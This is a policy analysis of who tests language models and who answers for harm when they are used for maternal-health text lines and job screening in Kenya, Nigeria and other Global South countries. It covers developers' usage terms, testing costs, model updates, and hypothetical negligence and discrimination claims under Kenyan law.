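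### Whether to copy Europe

Yilma and Mutung'u want African countries to regulate AI but object to their current approach. They point out that many countries already have data-protection laws they don't enforce, because they either never set up the oversight body or underfunded it. An AI law could go unenforced for the same reasons. The two also argue that European rules are designed for places with mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. Africa's first data-protection and cybercrime laws drew on European models too, and Yilma and Mutung'u suspect the poor fit is one reason enforcement is weak.

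The complaint about enforcement applies to any law, since even an AI law designed entirely in Nairobi would need inspectors and a budget. The real argument against copying foreign laws is that they may not fit local conditions, and the tests of hiring models support it. An employer could thoroughly document how its hiring model treats sex, age and race for a European regulator without ever checking whether it favours Kikuyu surnames over Luo ones.

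The best argument for copying the EU's rules is that it saves work. Some companies in the Global South already assess their AI to meet those rules. If Kenya accepted the documents from those assessments, these companies could comply cheaply and the regulator would receive evidence that it could not have produced itself. Developers may ignore a format that a small country invents for itself.

Lawmakers also have few other regulatory approaches to study. *Operationalising AI Safety* (Dash, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026) was written at a law university in Delhi to examine AI safety from the perspective of the Global South. It still draws heavily on rules from the EU, Britain and the United States, partly because little information was public about initiatives elsewhere.

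Yilma and Mutung'u don't consider the European approach inherently wrong, so a compromise seems possible. A country could adopt the European duty to produce evidence but decide for itself what the tests must cover, including which languages, which groups at risk of discrimination and which treatment guidelines. For health, this could be a single rule that anyone offering patients advice from a model must first send the regulator test results in each language they offer it in. A small office could enforce that, at least against local services.

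### Sharing the work between countries

Few countries can afford a full testing institute, so some are working together. The best-known group is the international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Kenya was its only developing-country member when Dias wrote in February 2026, although India and China have institutes or agencies of their own. A 2024 United Nations survey found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

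In 2025 the network's members pooled their work to test two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Kenya didn't have to invent a method or build the software, and the other members got Swahili prompts that they would have struggled to write. But the tests covered privacy, crime, copyright and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and did not measure whether medical advice was correct. The network can't order a developer to fix anything, and a member government can act on a result only through its own laws.

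Kenya is the network's only African member, so Swahili has a sponsor there but Hausa does not. Telugu shows that a language can be included without membership, but members choose which languages and dangers to test. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, complained of this structural exclusion when he welcomed the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which he called "timely but also late".

Research organisations formed that network in February 2026. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch lists five projects for its first year: benchmarks in several languages, a classification of harms to women, guidelines for government buyers, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether existing models meet clinicians' needs. Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures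 Lab argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and that civil society groups work close enough to real services to see risks that laboratory tests miss.

The network could provide some of the technical ability that regulators lack. It has no legal power, so it can only test systems that deployers and developers agree to open, and those with the worst results have the least reason to agree. Orembo's proposed African Union institute would need powers from its member states for the same reason.

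Several such networks were starting at the same time, including others in Africa, in China and within the UN. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, urged them to coordinate and to focus on problems that need work across borders. Without coordination, three networks might, for example, each write a Swahili benchmark and leave Hausa without one.

Countries that share a language would be natural partners for testing. Hausa is widely spoken in Niger as well as Nigeria, and Swahili in Tanzania as well as Kenya. Clinicians from Nigeria and Niger could write one set of patients' questions and train one group of graders. They would need separate answer keys wherever the two countries' treatment guidelines differ, and each health ministry would decide what to do about a service that failed.

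## Who is able to test, and who answers for harm today?

When the Nigerian charity connects its Hausa text line to a model, it agrees to the developer's terms of use, which already make the charity responsible for most of what could go wrong.

### What developers leave to their customers

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on health, law and hiring. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The rules apply to customers who use a model to advise someone on their own medical or legal problem, or to rank or reject job applicants. A qualified person with the authority to change each recommendation must meaningfully review it first, and remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the patient, client or applicant that AI was involved. Under an earlier version, described in Anthropic's *Usage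 Policy Update*, similar requirements applied only when consumers saw the output.

These rules would greatly change the Hausa line. Anthropic treats interpreting someone's symptoms for triage as medical advice but exempts general information, such as facts about nutrition. The model could answer a question about what to eat without review, but if a woman reported a severe headache and blurred vision, a nurse would have to read the model's reply before it was sent. The nurse would arguably also have to check how the model sorts messages, since marking one as routine is a triage decision.

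That would catch many of the missed emergencies, but it would take a lot of staff time. On a service as busy as PROMPTS, spending one minute checking each of the 15,000 daily questions would take 250 hours, or about 31 eight-hour shifts, but Jacaranda employs only 18 nurses.

Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), customers may not offer tailored advice that requires a licence without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". OpenAI doesn't define appropriate involvement, which could mean a nurse who reads every reply or one who helped to write the model's instructions. The policies also require a person to review high-stakes automated steps in medicine, law and employment.

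OpenAI states in its *Service terms* (2026) that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Yet it helped pay for Penda's study and advised on AI Consult, a tool for improving diagnosis and treatment. These positions are formally compatible because the terms leave compliance with medical law to the customer, but OpenAI can hardly say that it didn't foresee medical use.

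Google has stricter terms. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid using the service in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. The Indian WhatsApp assistant that runs on a Gemini model isn't necessarily breaking any rule, because Google Cloud has separate terms. For hiring, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions made without human supervision if they materially harm people's rights. A ban on medical advice may keep some careless services from opening, but it also gives the developer less reason to test such advice in Hausa.

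Google also releases open-weight health models, including MedGemma, one of the small models in the Hausa study. Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), the user must decide whether a model is suitable, seek any approval that health regulators require, and accept the risks. Users may not do anything that could lead a regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. If Google thinks this may happen, it can end the agreement, and the user must delete every copy of the model. So if Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board tried to hold Google responsible for a maternal-health app, the app's developer might have to delete the model it runs on.

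None of these rules requires a customer to test the model in the language its users speak. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* (November 2024) comes closest, because it requires customers to test the service for accuracy in their own use cases. But the contract is for customers who handle health data under American privacy law, so a clinic in Kano would normally have no reason to sign it.

Outsiders who want to run the missing tests also face unclear rules. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" but allows evaluation and benchmarking. A researcher in Lagos who wants to know how a model responds to a Hausa request for methods of self-harm can't easily tell whether her work would be prohibited or allowed. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, but this lets the company decide who may look for faults in its own models.

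### What developers test themselves

Developers have run some tests in African languages. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. They translated a set of school science questions and a test of common misconceptions, and wrote a new reading test. OpenAI published the results and released the test material for others to use. On one test, the small GPT-4o mini scored 93.9 in English and 58.5 in Hausa. From these scores, a charity would have known that the model did worse in Hausa, but the tests did not measure whether its medical advice was safe.

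OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) groups its main safety results by type of danger, such as self-harm or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the charity can't use them as the miss rate in its safety claim. OpenAI also had to correct the model's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing the card because it had set up the test wrongly, which shows that even a developer with plenty of money and staff needs somebody to check its work.

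Developers know that their models are safer in some languages than in others. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of the developer Cohere, describes a large gap between a few dominant languages and many others. Companies still sell their models in those other languages. The Swahili version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as state of the art for professional work. OpenAI should be able to show Swahili-speaking buyers how safe the model is for that work in Swahili.

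Interviews suggest that few developers compare harms between countries. In *Building LLMs?*, Popken and Raman (2026) report interviewing 56 experts and professionals in 24 countries for a study of law, education and journalism. No company they spoke to said it had evaluated harms in many countries at once. This evidence is only suggestive, because they don't give the number of companies and a company might not mention everything it does.

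Popken and Raman also found that professionals in the Global South tended to use models for more ambitious tasks than their counterparts in richer countries, often because lawyers or teachers were scarce. If that is right, developers know least about harm in the places where people depend most on the output. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, companies should look for such harm. Dias argues that AI assurance is one way to meet that responsibility, but a patient can't sue a company for ignoring the principles.

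### What testing costs a clinic or charity

If the developer doesn't test the service, the deployer has to pay for testing. No clinic chain or charity seems to have published a full budget for testing a language model, but figures from Kenya and Rwanda indicate the rough cost.

At four US cents per patient, the model for AI Consult would cost Penda about $16,000 a year across 16 clinics. The Hausa charity's narrow test of 900 answers would cost about the same, at $16,500. A charity that answers 20,000 women a year at four cents each would spend $800 on the model and about 20 times as much on the same test.

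Testing a tool in use costs more. For Penda's first study of the automatic version, physicians rated 5,666 visit records. At the Rwandan rate of $9.17 per rating, one rating for each record would cost about $52,000, although reading a visit record is a different job from grading a short answer. The deployer also has to recruit the graders, get ethical approval and build the software. According to Dias, mapping the risks, designing the tests and running them can take several months or more.

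If forty charities each tested the same model on the same Hausa emergencies, they would spend $660,000 in total, mostly to learn the same thing. They could share that test, but each would still need to check its own instructions, staff and referral arrangements.

Few clinic chains could afford a study like Penda's, which was possible because OpenAI helped pay for it. But OpenAI also supplied the model being tested, so a donor with no financial interest in the result would be a better source of money.

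No major donor seems to have published a rule making a local test a condition of every grant for an AI service. Donors do pay for evaluations of particular projects, but a charity can still receive money to launch an untested service. A donor could easily change this, without a new law or a technical institute, by adding $16,500 to the grant for a test in Hausa and withholding the launch money until it had seen the results. It would have to accept a bad result, though, and a donor that has promised to reach a million women may be as reluctant to hear one as the charity. Donors have no such influence over an employer that buys its own hiring software or a lawyer with a chatbot subscription.

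### When the developer replaces the model

Suppose the charity does test the model and finds no missed emergencies among 600 cases. If the developer withdraws that version six months later, the charity must switch to another or close the line, and its test results cover only the withdrawn version.

A model can change while its name stays the same, though developers usually let customers choose a dated version and keep it for a while. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. A charity that recorded only the model's name in its test report might not know exactly which version it had tested.

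The new version will probably be better on average, but it can still bring new faults. For example, the old version might miss ten emergencies in 10,000 and the new one only five, but three of those five might be new mistakes. The nurses may have learned to watch for the old mistakes, and the charity may have written instructions to prevent them, so the new ones could be harder to catch.

A full repeat of the test on three emergencies would cost another $16,500. The charity can get an early warning for much less by running the new version in the background, where it sorts the same messages but only the old version's results are used. If the line receives 500 messages a day and the two versions disagree about urgency on 2 per cent of them, a nurse has ten messages a day to read. In two weeks, she will see 140 cases in which at least one version was wrong. The comparison won't reveal emergencies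 that both versions miss, so it can't replace the full test. It also works only if the developer keeps the old version available long enough.

An open-weight model has an advantage here because the charity can keep the exact file it tested. It can keep MedGemma as long as Google doesn't end the agreement.

The developer knows when it will change a model and what it has altered, while the charity knows which messages matter. None of the terms described above obliges the charity to re-test or the developer to help. Even OpenAI's healthcare contract does not specify another test when the model changes.

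### A harmed patient in Kenya

If people expect to pay for the harm they cause, liability gives them a reason to test. No Kenyan court seems to have ruled on harm from a language model's advice, so the two cases below apply ordinary Kenyan law to invented facts.

A woman in Kisumu who is eight months pregnant texts a local charity that she has a bad headache and can't see clearly. These are danger signs of pre-eclampsia, a condition that can cause seizures. The language model answering the charity's texts marks her message as routine and tells her to rest. She has a seizure that night and suffers permanent brain damage.

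| Whom her family could sue | What they must prove | Where the claim is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The charity | It owed her care, acted carelessly and so caused the injury | Proving that a correct reply would have prevented the injury |
| The charity's nurse | The nurse acted carelessly | The nurse never saw the message |
| The developer | It owed care to a stranger who used another organisation's service, acted carelessly and so caused the injury | Establishing that duty, and obtaining evidence from abroad |

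The family would have the best chance of success suing the charity. It invited pregnant women to ask about their symptoms, so a court would probably find that it owed her reasonable care. If it had never tested the model in Swahili, the family could argue that a reasonable charity would have done so. No Kenyan rule or professional custom yet specifies how much testing is reasonable, so both sides would have to call expert witnesses.

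Causation is harder. The family must show that a correct reply would more probably than not have prevented the injury. Suppose 70 per cent of women in her situation would have reached a hospital in time if told to go, and treatment would have prevented the injury in 60 per cent of those cases. The chance that a correct reply would have saved her is then

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

which is below one half. The court would also consider her own circumstances, such as the distance to the hospital and whether someone could drive her. But on these figures alone she would lose, although the reply clearly made her position worse. If the charity gives the same bad reply to 100 such women, it causes about 42 injuries and may not have to pay for any of them.

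The family would also need the charity's record of the messages and the version of the model. If the developer has withdrawn that version, no expert can test it with the same question. The family normally has three years to sue for negligence. If they win, the charity may have no insurance and little money.

Suing the developer would be expensive. The family would have to persuade the Kenyan court to take the case against a foreign company, and might then have to enforce the judgment in the United States. The developer's terms don't bind the family, because the woman never agreed to them. But the developer could point out that it did not intend the model for diagnosis, and that the charity had chosen the instructions and decided not to have a nurse check the replies.

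If an injured person wins a case against the developer, the charity could still have to pay. Anyone who uses Google's open-weight health models agrees to cover the company's costs if that use injures someone, unless the law prohibits such a clause. Under the same agreement, disputes between Google and the charity go to courts in California.

The family would have a simpler case if a clinical officer had examined her at a clinic and sent her home. They could sue the clinic for its employee's carelessness without proving anything about the model, because a green tick doesn't excuse an officer for missing obvious danger signs. They would still have to prove that the carelessness caused the harm. Leaving the decision with a professional gives the patient a clearer route to compensation, even if the professional doesn't reliably catch the model's errors.

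A woman who asked a general chatbot would be in a worse position than one who wrote to the charity, because no local organisation would have invited her question and she would have accepted the developer's terms herself. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim liability for the accuracy of their consumer health services. The lawyer Brenda Leong, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thinks users have some responsibility to understand that a machine is not their doctor or lawyer. That is reasonable to expect of an advocate, but it is a lot to expect of a woman who has no doctor to compare the chatbot with.

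Invented legal citations show who is held responsible in practice. Canadian courts and tribunals flagged at least 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and 13 April 2026. In 113 of those decisions, the person who submitted the citations had no lawyer, so no professional was responsible for checking them. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026), an opinion article, complains that courts have penalised lawyers and litigants but have asked the AI companies nothing.

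### A rejected applicant in Kenya

Suppose a Luo accountant applies for a job in Nairobi, and the employer's model ranks her below Kikuyu applicants with similar qualifications. The recruiter reads only the top ten CVs and rejects everyone else.

The law protects the job applicant better than it protects the patient. Kenya's Employment Act forbids employers from discriminating against job applicants, directly or indirectly, on grounds of ethnic origin, and puts the burden of disproving discrimination on the employer. An employer that had never tested its model for ethnic bias would struggle to disprove it.

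But the courts generally expect an applicant to show some basis for the claim first, and she doesn't know how the other applicants ranked. She may not even know that the employer used a model. If the model is Claude, Anthropic's policy requires the employer to tell her, but only Anthropic can enforce the policy.

Statistics could provide the basis she needs. If the employer shortlisted 4 of 20 Kikuyu applicants and 2 of 20 Luo applicants, the gap could easily be due to chance. If it shortlisted 40 of 200 and 20 of 200, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. Only the employer has the list of applicants, and it may never have recorded their ethnic groups. A court can order the employer to disclose documents, but she has to start a case before she knows whether they will help her.

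She could start more cheaply under Kenya's Data Protection Act. She can ask the employer for the data it holds about her, which may include her score, and complain to the Data Commissioner if it refuses. The Act also limits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The employer would reply that a recruiter made the decision. If the recruiter never opened her CV, she could argue that the model alone had rejected her, but the outcome would depend on how strictly the Commissioner or a court reads "solely".

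She would find it harder to sue the developer, because the Employment Act places the duty on the employer. Anthropic's policy prohibits using its models to discriminate by ethnicity or caste, but it doesn't require employers to check for such discrimination, so an employer could break the rule for years without knowing.

The patient's claim would probably fail because causation is hard to prove, and the applicant's would probably fail because she couldn't see the evidence. Neither the charity nor the employer has much reason to fear a lawsuit, so liability currently gives them little reason to test. Liability could even discourage testing, because a test that reveals a problem also creates a record that they knew about it.

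### Whether Europe's AI Act reaches these cases

The European Union's AI Act mostly does not apply to these services. It covers deployers based in the EU and companies, wherever they are based, that sell AI systems or general-purpose models there. It also covers companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU.

A Kenyan charity advising Kenyan women and a Nairobi employer hiring for its own office both fall outside all of these categories. The Act would probably cover a Nairobi firm that screens applicants for a Dutch company, because the Dutch company uses the rankings in Europe. It could also cover a Dutch charity that ran the Kisumu text line, as a deployer based in the EU, if the line counts as a system the Act regulates.

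The developer of the Kenyan charity's model probably also sells it in Europe, where the EU AI Act requires developers to document their models and, for the most capable ones, assess the most serious risks. But the Act defines those risks by their effect on the European market, so a developer could comply without testing its model in Swahili.

Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, they will require data that take account of the place where the provider intends people to use the system. This requirement is close to what the charity's users need, but it will protect them only if the service has a European connection. Even then, the Act doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation.

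### Who has what each test needs

Testing a system requires access to it, knowledge of what a good result looks like, and money. The test may never happen unless someone has a binding duty to run it. The table shows the usual situation in Africa and Asia, though particular countries or companies may differ.

| Testing task | Who has the access | Who has the knowledge | Who has the money | Who has the duty today |
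|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Developers, deployers and outsiders who pay for access | Local speakers, including clinicians and lawyers | Developers, some donors | Usually nobody |
| Local guidelines | Deployers, who write the model's instructions | Local professionals and ministries | Developers, some donors | Makers of medical devices, where the regulator demands evidence |
| Workflow | Deployers | The deployer's own staff | Large deployers, some donors | Deployers, but only a general duty of care |
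| Bias | Developers for the model; employers for the working system | Local researchers and communities | Developers and large employers | Employers must not discriminate, but usually need not test |
| Monitoring | Deployers, and developers for some of the messages | Professionals who can follow up cases | Large deployers, some donors | Makers of registered devices; otherwise usually nobody |
| Re-testing after updates | Deployers, if the developer gives notice | Developers know what changed; deployers know what matters | Developers, and rarely deployers | Usually nobody |

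A large clinic chain comes closest to having all four for workflow. Penda, for example, could watch its own clinicians, understood why they ignored the alerts, found money for the study and owed its patients a duty of care. In every other row, the four are split among different parties.

Requiring only developers to test would work best for language, because they have the money to hire people who know the languages, as OpenAI did for five African languages. But a developer won't learn that a particular clinic never takes children's blood pressure unless the clinic gives it access. If only deployers had to test, a small charity could observe its own service but couldn't pay for 900 graded answers every time the model changed.

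Public bodies can create duties more easily than anyone else in the table, but they would depend on others for access and often for knowledge. Professionals already have duties under their own codes and the developers' terms, but they see one case at a time. A nurse who reads a good reply can't know that one reply in 50 is dangerous. Popken and Raman describe a chatbot that gives legal information to people in Singapore's small claims tribunals. No lawyers take part in these tribunals, so a rule that relies on a professional to check the answers would not protect those people.

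The argument for putting access first depends on monitoring models and re-testing them after updates. This is a serious weakness, because usually nobody has a specific duty to do either, and small deployers can rarely afford to.

A duty to test can work only if the party it falls on has what testing requires, or can buy, borrow or demand it. If a law obliges a rich developer to test in Hausa, the developer will probably hire Hausa speakers, because it can pay them. If the same law applies to a charity with one nurse, the charity will probably tick a box on a form without doing the testing.

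### Whether shared responsibility leaves no one responsible

If everyone shares responsibility for testing, each party can blame the others. The developer can point to its terms, the charity to the developer's test scores, and the nurse to the message she never received. All three explanations could be true, and the woman in Kisumu could still get no redress.

That objection is strong against a vague duty on everybody, but weaker against a division of labour. A rule could make the developer answerable for basic accuracy in each language it advertises and for giving notice of changes. The charity could be answerable for its instructions, its staff and what happens to the women who write in. One party would also need to confirm that everything was in place before the line opened. The charity is the natural choice because it decides when to open, but it would need a right to see the developer's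 results so that it did not have to vouch for tests it had never seen.

Where several careless parties cause the same injury, Kenyan law generally lets the victim recover full compensation from any one of them, who can then claim contributions from the others. The family in Kisumu wouldn't have to work out each party's share before being paid, but they would still have to prove that the party they sued was careless and that this caused the injury. A contract like Google's could also make the charity cover the developer's share. To make developers bear part of the cost, a legislature would have to restrict such clauses, at least when the customer is too small to negotiate.

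Stricter duties might also lead charities to close lines that do more good than harm. That risk is smaller if charities also get money for the test. If a donor pays for the launch and nobody pays for the test, a careful charity may decide not to open a line, while a careless one opens one anyway.
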